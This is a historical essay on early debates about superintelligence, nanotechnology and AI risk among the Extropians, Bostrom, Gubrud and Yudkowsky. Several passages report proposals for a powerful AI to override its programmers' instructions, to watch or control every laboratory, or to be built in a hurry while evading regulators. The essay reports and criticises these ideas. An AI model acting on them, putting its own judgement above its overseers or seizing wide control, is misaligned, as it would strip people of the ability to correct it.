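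Finding life elsewhere would then be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps were easy. In the finished paper, *The Great Filter*, Hanson wrote that the easier it was for life to reach the human stage, "the bleaker our future chances probably are".

Hanson worked out much of this in public. When Bostrom raised a point about how life might spread between planets, Hanson replied that he had thought of it that weekend and had just revised the paper. He also credited Bostrom with a point about what the search for alien signals implies. A week after posting the paper, Hanson apologised for changing it so often that ten readers had probably read ten different versions. One reader thought that engineering on the scale of stars might be impossible, which would explain why the stars look natural. Hanson answered with a more modest example, in which colonists turn a star's asteroids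 into orbiting solar collectors.

The argument gave its readers a reason to take extinction seriously even if they did not know what would cause it. It does not point to AI in particular. An AI that destroyed its makers is a poor candidate for the filter, because it too might well expand to gather matter and energy, and that expansion would be visible.

In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) applied the same style of reasoning to AI. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whether it runs on a computer, a network or an augmented brain. He expected computers to match the brain's processing power within a few decades if chips kept improving at the usual rate, and wrote that "what is physically possible" supported this conclusion. He also expected neuroscientists to learn how the brain works, so that programmers could copy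 its methods. This second part of the forecast is much weaker than the first, because physical limits can't be used to estimate how long it will take to understand the brain.

Several of the FAQ's ideas about superintelligence were already in print when the list passed them on. Good had called a superintelligent machine the last invention that people need to make. Bostrom distinguished weak superintelligence, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superintelligence, which is better in quality, and explained that no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into a human one. Vinge had made the same distinction in 1993, also using a dog as his example.

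The FAQ is more original about priorities. Bostrom wrote that "the big question" was how to make superintelligence likely to benefit humans rather than harm them, and that people had to start thinking about it before the technology existed. He wanted economists, philosophers, military strategists and legislators to help, because the question went far beyond computer science. He thought it might be the most important task humanity would ever face. Most people on the list where he posted the FAQ were discussing other subjects, but the priorities he described are close to a programme for the institutes that came later.

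### Arguing about extreme scenarios

The members were willing to discuss almost anything, but often disagreed. In July 1997 Finney considered whether the "matter compilers" in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* would avoid grey goo, and thought they probably could not copy themselves. In January 1998 he and Dai discussed what people would owe to conscious beings they had created inside a computer. Finney wondered whether such beings should live without "an unpleasant moment", or whether their creators might have reason to make them suffer.

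The list also carried open doubt about runaway AI. One member argued in September 1996 that a superintelligence could improve itself in a way that people and companies cannot, because it would understand its own workings and could reprogram itself. Hanson asked why it would understand itself any better than people understand themselves, and added that even full understanding might not bring much improvement. His objection identified a real gap in Good's argument, which needs a machine that is better at designing machines. A machine with access to its own code does not necessarily know how to improve it.

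In December 1998 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about what a superintelligence should want. Bostrom (1998) thought a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms, so its builders had to define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and give the machine a strong desire to live by it.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody could foresee everything such a rule implied. If the builders defined "human" too rigidly, the machine might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to change anything about themselves, even their boredom. Bostrom agreed that a mistake could be disastrous but thought this one unlikely. He suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic vote.

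Yudkowsky's second objection was that it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans. Bostrom answered that people could not be expected to engineer their own "martyrdom". He also argued, without appealing to self-interest, that humanity should be spared as a kind of insurance. He reasoned that the universe has plenty of resources, so little would be lost by sparing humanity even if human life turned out to have no great value, while destroying it would be a catastrophe if it did have great value.

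The main problems of AI alignment already appear here: how to state a goal, how to make a machine care about it, and what happens if the statement is slightly wrong. None of them depends on assemblers. Belonging to the list also did not determine a member's view of AI risk. Yudkowsky, who later coined the term Friendly AI for a machine that stays benevolent as it improves itself, was at this point arguing against a requirement to protect humans.

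### The forecasts of 1995

In 1995 seven futurists in the Extropians' circle, including Drexler and Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive. These ranged from indefinite human lifespans to machines that eat asteroids and reproduce, neither of which exists. Drexler expected that within about thirty years complete assemblers would exist, doctors would be able to revive cryonics patients, people would have uploaded their minds to computers, and a substantial part of the economy would have left the Earth. By December 2026 none of this had happened, and his forecasts had been the least accurate of the seven.

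The misses are linked, because Drexler's method of reviving a patient depends on assemblers. If assemblers are late, revival is late too. Counting two separate failures makes his judgement look worse than it was. But the same dependence was a weakness of the whole programme, since one delay could hold up nearly everything the Extropians hoped for.

By giving dates, Drexler had also broken his own rule from *Engines of Creation*, that physics can set limits on what a technology will do but not on when it will arrive. The failed dates therefore do not refute his case that assemblers are possible. If assemblers arrive by the 2050s, he will have been wrong by a factor of two, but accepting an error that large would excuse almost any late forecast. His 1986 forecast of a worldwide hypertext system within about ten years was more accurate.

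His optimism about nanotechnology was fairly normal in this circle. In May 1997 Finney told members who were thinking of pooling their money to invest that nanotechnology was a bad investment for the moment. He pointed to an online game, based on an idea of Hanson's, in which players bet on future events. Their bets implied that nanoscale robot arms and circuits would arrive around 2025. Two days later, Finney (1997), in *Nanotech startup*, reported that a Texas company called Zyvex had just been founded to develop the first assembler and mentioned a timescale of "5+ years". He still advised against investing.

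Members did try to make such claims testable. In August 1997 Finney opened betting on when someone would win the Foresight Institute's Feynman Grand Prize, whose criteria were specific enough to prevent later arguments about whether a prediction had come true. A winner had to build 32 copies of a robot arm that fits in a cube 100 nanometres wide and positions things to within 0.1 nanometres, and 32 copies of a tiny adding machine.

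Yudkowsky reached a similar date for a different event. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, forecast the Singularity for about 2025 in a few lines of arithmetic:

1. The brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of 1996 managed 10¹². Closing the gap takes a little under 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each.
2. After that, the researchers who design faster computers are themselves computers. Each doubling still takes 18 months of their thinking, but they think twice as fast every time.
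3. In calendar time the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on. The total is 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3 years, by which point computing power has become infinite.

The last step assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each one needed twice as much thought as the last, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and computer speeds would keep doubling every 18 months. Yudkowsky was not entirely serious about the calculation and called the arguments "totally implausible". He noted that a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world after four days, but added that bacteria cannot think.

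The hope of personal survival may have led some forecasters to choose earlier dates, but it does not explain all such forecasts. In a 1993 talk, the computer scientist Pattie Maes compared public predictions of when people would be able to move their minds into computers with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. The dates matched for each of them, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who heard the talk and whose account appears in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). Drexler, who was born in 1955, fits the pattern, as thirty years from 1995 is 2025, the year he would turn seventy. But thirty years is also a round number, and Yudkowsky would be only 45 or 46 in 2025.

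### Mark Gubrud and "artificial general intelligence"

The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, comes from the nanotechnology side of the circle. Mark Gubrud, of the physics department at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written for the Foresight Institute's fifth conference on molecular nanotechnology in 1997 and listed in its abstract as a poster. Gubrud (1997) warned that assemblers and advanced AI would destroy the military balance that had kept the nuclear powers from fighting each other.

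He argued that if assemblers could copy themselves in about fifteen minutes, a country could turn all its available raw materials into weapons in as little as a day. A rival that started one generation of copying later would have roughly half the forces, and one that started an hour later would be outnumbered sixteen to one. No government could safely wait to see what the other side was doing, so each would have a strong reason to start first and in secret.

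The danger depends less on the copying speed than one might think. At the slower rate in *Nanosystems*, 10,000 seconds per doubling, an hour's lead gives an advantage of only about 1.3 to one, but a day's lead still gives about 400 to one if neither side has run out of materials.

Gubrud then argued that the race would probably end in war. Large numbers of small machines from both sides would mix in the oceans and in orbit. An attacker could order all its machines to strike at the same moment, while the victim's order to hit back could travel no faster than light. The closer together the machines were, the greater the advantage of striking first. Nuclear weapons might not deter an attack, because assemblers could dig shelters for whole populations and build huge numbers of interceptors. He admitted that a threatened country could respond by making far more nuclear weapons, perhaps millions,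 which would prolong deterrence in a more frightening form.

Gubrud presented AI as another route to the same crisis. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". Such systems need not be conscious or resemble people. Human beings had always limited what armies could do, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. With AGI, a government could have factories and forces that obey "without delay or resistance". Drexler had worried that such a state could discard its own people, whereas Gubrud worried mainly about what it would do to other states.

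Gubrud mentioned that machines might escape human control, and cited Vinge on the Singularity. But he thought it even more frightening that a technology beyond human understanding might be "committed to warfare and divided against itself". The danger in his paper comes from governments that own obedient machines. Later writers used his term, AGI, mainly in arguments about a different threat, machines with goals of their own.

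Gubrud also rejected the strategy in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which requires a leading force to stay ahead long enough to build defences. He expected several countries to develop assemblers at about the same time, and thought that even an all-out national effort would gain a few years at most. Many of Foresight's members were space enthusiasts, but Gubrud called the hope of escaping into space before the fighting started "unrealistic fantasy", because a war would follow those who left.

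Instead, he wanted arms control. He thought countries should ban weapons in orbit, settle who owns the resources of the sea and space before anyone can exploit them, finish nuclear disarmament and let one another inspect their territory. Eventually they would need a single international security system. Most of this came from the history and theory of the Cold War, and it was nearly the reverse of what the Extropians wanted, although he and they drew on the same conferences and books.

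Gubrud's term did not catch on. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel preferred it to "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

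This is Goertzel's own recollection. He knew the Extropians well enough to write about them in 2000, so he or Legg could have seen the phrase and forgotten it. But "general intelligence" was a standard term in psychology, so neither man needed a source to put "artificial" in front of it. The term probably spread from Legg's use. Gubrud's use came earlier but had no influence, much like Feynman's talk.

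People now use the term "AGI" more loosely than Gubrud did. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Gubrud's definition at least suggests a test, which is whether a factory or an army could run without people.

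## The argument for building AI before nanotechnology, 1998 to 2002

Yudkowsky wanted greater-than-human intelligence before he came to fear any technology that might arrive first. In November 1996 he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, arguing that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful. Two years later he was telling the Extropians that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology or everyone would probably die. He thought delaying AI made extinction more likely, whereas most later writing on AI risk treats AI as the danger and more time as the remedy.

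### Attack and defence

In *Raised in Technophilia*, an essay about his youth, Yudkowsky describes learning to distrust anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He assumed they wanted either applause or regulation. The "first crack" in this outlook came in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about whether nanotechnology would favour attackers over defenders. Some enthusiasts expected defence to be easy and talked of unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had been ahead of defence since 1945. He added that nobody could secure even computer networks, where people can observe and control every bit. By the end of the debate he had noticed for the first time that "the survival of Earth-originating intelligent life" was at risk, where before he had thought only individual lives were.

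He does not identify the debate, but a likely candidate is "Goo prophylaxis", a thread on the Extropians' list in August and September 1997. His NANO post about a secret group of benefactors belongs to the same discussion. In that thread, Carl Feynman (1997) described the standard scenario, in which someone goes very quickly from present technology to machines made of diamond-like material, and an army fighting them would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship. He thought this scenario was wrong. The next day, he argued that engineers would have to work their way up through weaker materials, and that each stage would take thousands of years of work by good scientists and engineers. Nobody could do all of this alone and in secret, and by the time anyone had diamond-like weapons, the world would have had years of practice against lesser ones.

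Bostrom asked why each stage should take so long, and distinguished accidental grey goo from "black goo" designed as a weapon. He argued that even replicators that could not survive outdoors would give their owner an immense advantage, because they could make unlimited military equipment in tanks at almost no cost. Yudkowsky went further and wrote that nanotechnology could "utterly subdue the enemy within days". Forste (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, replied that nanotechnology did not exist yet and so could not subdue anyone, and that crude early designs should be easy to counter. Bostrom and Carl Feynman agreed in the thread that a defensive "immune system" would have to cover the whole Earth, though Feynman saw no need for it to be a single system.

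The members disagreed mainly about how quickly nanotechnology would develop. Defenders could learn from each stage if it arrived gradually, but if it arrived all at once, the first group to have it would face no prepared defence. Yudkowsky expected it to arrive all at once. In August 1999 den Otter, another member of the list, quoted him as expecting "virtually everything Drexler ever wrote about" within a year of the first assembler. Neither side had any evidence from experience, since nobody had built an assembler.

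By January 1999 Yudkowsky had decided that Drexler's active shields were "a pipe dream". He thought they might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military designs. The only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen was Gubrud's conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Like Gubrud, he concluded that nanotechnology would give an advantage to whoever struck first and that deterrence would fail. Nuclear powers that felt threatened might then attack first.

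Yudkowsky names the source and repeats its main argument, which is good evidence that Gubrud's analysis of nanotechnological war influenced him. Gubrud's term AGI had no such traceable influence. Yudkowsky did not adopt Gubrud's proposal to prevent the war through treaties and inspections, and instead wanted a superintelligence to exist before the war could start.

### The forecast and the plan

Yudkowsky had already written in late 1998 that he wanted to build AI "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He said he could not try to slow them down, because that would only put the technology in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's. Billy Brown, a regular critic on the list, quoted the message in his reply.

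In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that researchers at Zyvex or Foresight would naively publish what they knew and that someone would then use it to reduce the Earth to grey goo. He suggested precautions, including having researchers work in groups of three, giving them the best available truth tests and, less realistically, keeping the equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. But he saw "a quick kill via AI" as humanity's main hope.

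His estimates of the danger from that March survive in a reply from den Otter. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to surpass humans was 2020, but expected nanotechnological war before 2015. On his most optimistic estimate, his own AI project could succeed by 2006, but the war could come as early as 2003. The war came first in both comparisons, so he was forecasting that AI would come too late unless someone sped it up. He concluded that he could not be "picky" about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

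The forecast's dates were wrong, since by 2015 no one had built an assembler, let alone fought a war with its products. Humanity's survival alone does not refute a 30% chance of surviving, but the forecast also required a technology that did not arrive. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a later critique, argues that Yudkowsky made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career.

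In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology" and proposed a project to build a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. He based the deadline partly on Drexler's forecast, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. Yudkowsky expected it sooner after hearing about new laboratory results and large investments, and gave even odds of nanotechnology by 2010.

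Yudkowsky expected that, if nobody intervened, AI would arrive in 2020 and the uploading of human minds in 2040. To have either by 2010, he would need to bring AI forward by ten years or uploading by thirty, and he thought AI research was also much easier to accelerate. He had ruled out enhancing human brains because that would also take too long. In September 1998 he told the list that enhancement has to begin in infancy to be really effective, so each attempt would take at least a decade.

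*The Plan to Singularity* relied on commercial software to speed up AI development. Volunteers would develop an open-source AI framework that helped programmers write and debug code. Companies would adopt it to save money, and their improvements would flow back into the project. Later versions would improve their own code, and eventually a research team would run a true seed AI on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky took Lenat's EURISKO as his model, which was also Drexler's main example of automated design. He wrote that he aspired "to be the Drexler of transhuman AI".

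Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology to arrive first. The most urgent task would then be to build survival stations in space, away from the fighting. The survival of individuals, "including ourselves", would have to come second to that of the species, a notable priority for someone in a community so interested in personal immortality. He also wanted to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance, which would run on the tiny, very fast computers that nanotechnology should make possible and use enormous searches to make up for its lack of intelligence. Yudkowsky (2000) told someone who hoped to prevent nanotechnological war that this was hopeless in the long run, but that it would be enough to delay the war for a couple of years after the computers arrived. For the brute-force approach he wanted about 10²¹ operations per second, ten thousand times his 1996 estimate for a human brain.

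*The Plan to Singularity* discusses speed much more than safety. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was that the organisation's directors would lose their nerve just before the AI was ready to run, or insist on "unworkable Asimov Laws", named after the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to continue anonymously, if governments tried to regulate AI. He shared the Extropians' distrust of the state, and the deadline gave him another reason to avoid it.

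### The ordering argument

Yudkowsky gave the argument its clearest form in April 2001, by which time he was using the term Friendly AI. He wrote that Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology because success with Friendly AI would improve the chances of success with nanotechnology more than the reverse. Bostrom published his own version in 2002.

The argument can be written with four probabilities. Let *a*₁ be the chance of surviving AI if it comes first, and *n*₂ the chance of then surviving nanotechnology with a friendly AI's help. Let *n*₁ be the chance of surviving nanotechnology if it comes first, and *a*₂ the chance of then surviving AI. If humanity has to face both, AI should come first when

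*a*₁ × *n*₂ > *n*₁ × *a*₂

or, after rearranging,

*n*₂ / *n*₁ > *a*₂ / *a*₁.

The left side of the second line measures how much a friendly AI helps with nanotechnology, and the right side measures how much mastering nanotechnology helps with AI.

Suppose people have a 40% chance of surviving AI if it comes first and a 30% chance of surviving nanotechnology if that comes first. Suppose also that a friendly AI would raise the chance of surviving nanotechnology to 95%, while experience with nanotechnology would raise the chance of surviving AI only to 50%. These numbers and the changes to them in the table are illustrative.

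| Assumption | AI first | Nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40% × 95% = 38% | 30% × 50% = 15% |
| AI is much more dangerous in either order | 10% × 95% = 9.5% | 30% × 12.5% = 3.8% |
| Haste makes AI more dangerous if it comes first | 10% × 95% = 9.5% | 30% × 50% = 15% |
| A friendly AI gives little protection from nanotechnology | 40% × 35% = 14% | 30% × 50% = 15% |
| Nanotechnology is milder, and people use the extra time to make AI safer | 40% × 95% = 38% | 60% × 70% = 42% |

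The second row shows why the argument appealed to someone unsure whether AI would be friendly. If AI is more dangerous, both totals fall, but the same order is still better as long as the danger rises equally in both cases. Yudkowsky could therefore admit that AI might kill everyone and still want it built before nanotechnology.

The third row shows the argument's main weakness, which is that it supports building AI first without establishing how fast to build it. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to come first and wanted to reverse that order by finishing AI ten years early, which might leave too little time to make it safe. In the example, rushing is worthwhile only if the chance of surviving AI stays above about 16%. Slowing nanotechnology would have avoided this problem, but he believed that careful developers would then lose to careless ones.

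The argument also requires the friendly AI to be extremely powerful. If attack beats defence, an AI that designs better shields will not help much. It would have to stop people from building the weapons, by watching or controlling every laboratory that could make them. In August 1999 Yudkowsky imagined a scenario with open-source seed AI code, a worldwide computer network and a Zyvex laboratory connected to the internet, after which "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". This resembles Drexler's idea of a leading force, except that a machine takes the place of the democracies.

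Finally, the formula assumes that both technologies are inevitable. In October 1999 Yudkowsky argued that both would keep getting easier to build until one person could do it, so no ban could last indefinitely. That is a reason to expect them eventually, but not necessarily within ten years.

### Replies on the list

Brown disputed the urgency, having never found grey goo plausible. Even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, and people would have to design them all. Until someone solved that problem, progress would come in "baby steps" and no group would get far ahead of the rest. This is close to Carl Feynman's argument, and the slow progress since then supports it. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change because he thought better tools would quickly build still better ones, but even tools that can build anything need designs. If AI is what solves the design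 problem, the most dangerous nanotechnology would not come before AI.

Brown also objected to the AI itself. Yudkowsky had asked whether Brown trusted humans more than AIs, and said he would trust an AI over any human, including himself. Brown did not trust "any single being with unlimited power". He thought people had a better chance if a large community of roughly equal individuals went through the Singularity together and restrained one another. In an August 1999 message that den Otter quoted, Max More took a similar position. He did not want anyone, even himself, to have total control, and he thought superintelligent beings would still benefit from cooperation.

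The objection is serious because the ordering argument works only if the AI is strong enough to stop everyone else. But Yudkowsky had already identified a weakness in Brown's alternative, which is that equals can restrain one another only while defence is possible. If any one of them can destroy the rest with a first strike, a community of thousands is more dangerous than a single ruler. Brown was not hostile to the project, and in January 1999 he asked where he could sign up, partly so that the AI would have a decent chance of being sane if a truck hit Yudkowsky.

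Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had compared the dangers wrongly. He described war with nanotechnology as "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but thought no one could resist or predict a Power, the list's word for a vastly superhuman mind. He preferred to escape to Mars and delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky replied that a Power might be benevolent, while "ravenous goo" could not. He argued that if everyone tried to be the only winner, they would sabotage one another's work, and each person's chance of winning would be one in six billion. He advised creating an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile.

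That reply answers den Otter's plan for personal victory but not his warning about Powers. In October another member, Xiaoguang Li, made the warning more general, suggesting a probability above 99% that humanity would be insignificant to a Power. Yudkowsky answered that he did not know, but would not put the probability below 10% or above 60%. It is unclear whether he meant the probability that humans would survive or that they would not matter. If Li was right, winning the race would mostly hasten humanity's end.

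### Relinquishment and waiting

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans extinct, which gave the list a new subject. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up the development of certain dangerous technologies. Eugene Leitl, who had argued with Yudkowsky about these risks for years, thought Joy was right about AI but wanted something less permanent. Leitl argued that even a small chance of catastrophe made it a terrible idea to build self-improving machines now, and that people should "just hold the horses until we're ready".

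Yudkowsky replied on 30 April 2001 that people who cannot tolerate any risk of extinction end up taking larger ones. He asked readers to compare two options. Relinquishment has a 1% chance of removing the risk entirely and a 99% chance of failing, in which case rogue groups develop AI or nanotechnology in secret and the risk of extinction is 60%. Going ahead has a certain risk of 20%. The total risk under relinquishment is

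0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

which is almost three times as high. He thought Joy preferred relinquishment only because he treated a 20% risk and a 60% risk as the same disaster.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumed numbers. With a 60% risk after failure, relinquishment is the better choice if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If the risk after failure is 25% instead, its chance of success needs to be only a little above one in five. Somebody who thinks a ban could work, or that secret projects would be small and slow, can therefore favour relinquishment without any "emotional intolerance" of risk. Yudkowsky gave a reason to think failure would be worse than open development, but he offered no evidence for 1%, 60% or 20%.

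Leitl's proposal also differs from the one in the calculation because he wanted to wait. Waiting is better if the danger during the wait is smaller than the benefit of being better prepared. Suppose that waiting carries a 5% risk of extinction from something else and reduces the later risk from AI from 20% to 10%. The total risk is then 5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%, which is lower than the 20% risk without waiting. If waiting carries a 15% risk, the total is 23.5% and waiting is worse. The argument therefore depends again on how soon nanotechnology will arrive. In October 2000 Leitl had written that people were lucky to be able to discuss crisis strategies "several decades" before these technologies were ready.

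Yudkowsky answered that he had explained in detail why slowing down increases risk, and that Leitl owed him an equally detailed explanation of why it would reduce risk. This put the burden of proof on those who argued for caution. Leitl could have given the simple reason that nobody yet knew how to make an AI friendly.

### The Singularity Institute and *Creating Friendly AI*

By this time Yudkowsky had an organisation. *The Plan to Singularity* had called for a non-profit because investors would want to keep the software private, and building a company would take so long that by the time it went public, "the planet will probably have fried". Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would be enough to start, and hoped that wealthy people in Silicon Valley would eventually pay for most of the work. He looked to Foresight and the Extropy Institute for guidance on setting up a charity, and wished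 he had a detailed history of Foresight.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000. Its founders soon dropped much of the original strategy, including the plan to develop AI as open-source software, and they thought an AI industry might be unnecessary. Yudkowsky had come to understand seed AI better and now believed a small private team might be able to build one. The founders still aimed to do so before nanotechnology was developed.

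Yudkowsky's views on safety changed more. In 1998 he warned that trying to control the Singularity would leave "a world scoured bare", because an AI could be controlled only if some form of insanity hid the truth from it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length proposal that the Institute launched in June 2001, still rejected control by force or deception. It argued that any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs will fail once the AI improves. But he now thought the designers had to give the AI the right goals.

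He defined a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans without harming them, and continues to do so however far it advances beyond human intelligence. In much of the book, he argues that people wrongly imagine AIs with human motives. Selfishness and resentment evolved in humans, so an AI will not develop them merely by being intelligent. Its builders therefore do not have to suppress a natural desire to rebel. Kindness does not appear automatically either, so they have to design a system that produces it.

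Yudkowsky wanted that system to let an AI correct its programmers' mistakes instead of following a list of rules. The AI should be able to treat what they tell it as imperfect evidence about what they are trying to achieve. As an example, he imagined two political parties fighting over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller should find out which side is safer and direct cars there, even if its programmers belong to the party that is wrong. This approach partly answers the problem of rigid definitions that he had raised with Bostrom in 1998.

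He also discussed an AI that, when asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, turns the whole solar system into computers and exterminates humanity in the process. Later writers used stories like this to show how an AI could kill people while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them. Yudkowsky was more hopeful. He reasoned that everyone who hears the story knows the AI has behaved badly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might not need crude restrictions. But an AI could understand these judgements without caring about them, so his design also had to make it care.

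Drexler endorsed the book, writing that the Institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future". Yudkowsky had suggested in *The Plan to Singularity* that an endorsement from Drexler might help him get access to nanotechnology laboratories. The endorsement shows that the leading nanotechnologist took Friendly AI seriously in 2001, but Drexler did not say in it that AI should come before nanotechnology or that anyone should hurry. Goertzel also endorsed the book.

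The policy chapter continues the earlier argument and compares the timing of Friendly AI with that of other technologies, greater computing power and unfriendly AI. The table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support for projects with a plus sign. The Institute also issued a shorter set of guidelines for AI developers. By then Yudkowsky counted unfriendly AI among the dangers, but he still thought the right response was to build a friendly AI quickly.

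### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Late in 2002, Yudkowsky concluded that he did not know how to build AI safely. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." He had realised that a person could do everything he was supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you". A good argument that building AI was the best available choice would not make the AI safe.

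This reversed the practical conclusion of 1999, when Yudkowsky had treated an uncertain AI as a gamble worth taking because the alternative was worse. Now he thought that an AI built without a precise understanding of its goals would almost certainly be fatal, and that his own project could have been the cause. In the terms of the ordering argument, he had lowered his estimate of *a*₁ for a hurried AI to almost nothing. How well a friendly AI would protect people from nanotechnology did not matter if they had no realistic chance of getting one by rushing.

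He may also have become more willing to consider slower routes. In 1998 he had dismissed human intelligence enhancement because the world might not last long enough. But in a message of 9 December 2002, he wrote that he would like to see organisations research it if someone would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. A reader who quoted this in the discussion below the essay could not tell whether the message came before or after the change of mind.

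In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky criticizes himself for not re-examining every conclusion he had reached as an enthusiast when he discovered that nanotechnology might kill everyone. Instead, he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", as he had already planned, "but now, with a different reason". If this account is right, he already had the goal of building AI, and the nanotechnology debate added urgency and a deadline. His messages from the time support most of it, since they show his hopes in 1996 and his fear from 1997 onwards. They also show that the fear determined his target date and his refusal to be selective about which AI to build.

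The same dispute soon arose over whether to race other AI developers. In the discussion of the 2008 essay, Shane Legg argued that if Yudkowsky insisted on solving friendliness first, someone else would probably build powerful AI before him and his work would not affect the future. Vladimir Nesov, a reader, replied that there was no point in getting there faster unless the plan led to a good outcome. Carl Shulman, another reader, thought that racing a more reckless competitor could be justified in principle, but that people are biased when judging whether it is. Yudkowsky, now on the side of caution, told Legg that researchers would not see what the problem required until they could turn their backs on "your rivals and the ticking clock".

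## Grey goo, self-regulation and the idea of existential risk, 1999 to 2003

Meanwhile, the nanotechnologists Yudkowsky hoped to beat were writing safety rules for themselves. On 19–21 February 1999, the Foresight Institute and the related Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California. The twelve participants, including Drexler, Peterson and Merkle, drafted what became the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology.

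### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute put version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology online for public comment in 2000. Their central rule is that an artificial replicator must not be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines call for designers to build this limit into the machine. A replicator could need an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, a design rule that follows Drexler's comparison with a car that cannot run on tree sap. It could also store no copying instructions and instead receive them by broadcast, so that copying stops when the operator switches off the transmitter.

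The Guidelines also aimed to stop replicators from evolving. Bacteria become resistant to drugs because copying errors occasionally produce a variant that survives better. Under the Guidelines, a replicator that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. A machine built from the scrambled blueprint would not work, so natural selection would have no working variants to act on.

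Under the Guidelines, anyone could have the products of molecular manufacturing unless those products threatened global security. Only people who had agreed to follow the Guidelines would get the tools for developing new products. Insurers might offer discounts to developers who complied, and companies or governments that refused would, if possible, lose access to technology and markets.

The participants used the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on genetic engineering as their model. Privately funded laboratories had voluntarily submitted their experiments for review under those rules. The comparison overstates Foresight's influence, because the NIH funded much of American biology and could withhold grants, while Foresight had little money to withhold. The NIH rules also applied to experiments that biologists were already doing in the 1970s, whereas nobody had built a replicator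 by 1999.

As a group, the participants did not endorse any treaty. They argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. This is a fair objection to relying on a treaty alone, but it applies at least as strongly to voluntary rules, which a weapons builder can ignore without breaking any law. The participants did want criminal penalties for misuse where appropriate, and hoped the Guidelines would eventually become specific enough to enforce, perhaps through random inspections.

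Merkle attached the Guidelines to his testimony to Congress in June 1999. Foresight also wanted funders of nanotechnology research to adopt them, but this proved difficult. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006), Neil Jacobstein, who chaired the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and led most of the revisions, blamed the Guidelines' explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation. He also had doubts about their technical assumptions. His conference abstract, *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development*, included the question of whether the Guidelines were right to assert that self-replicating assemblers are possible in theory. By 2006 he was writing that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators, which made rules about what factories produce more important than rules about replication.

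### Joy and relinquishment

The workshop participants were still debating whether the Guidelines were ready for wide publication when Bill Joy's essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay that March, called him an "unlikely prophet" because his industry was usually optimistic about technology.

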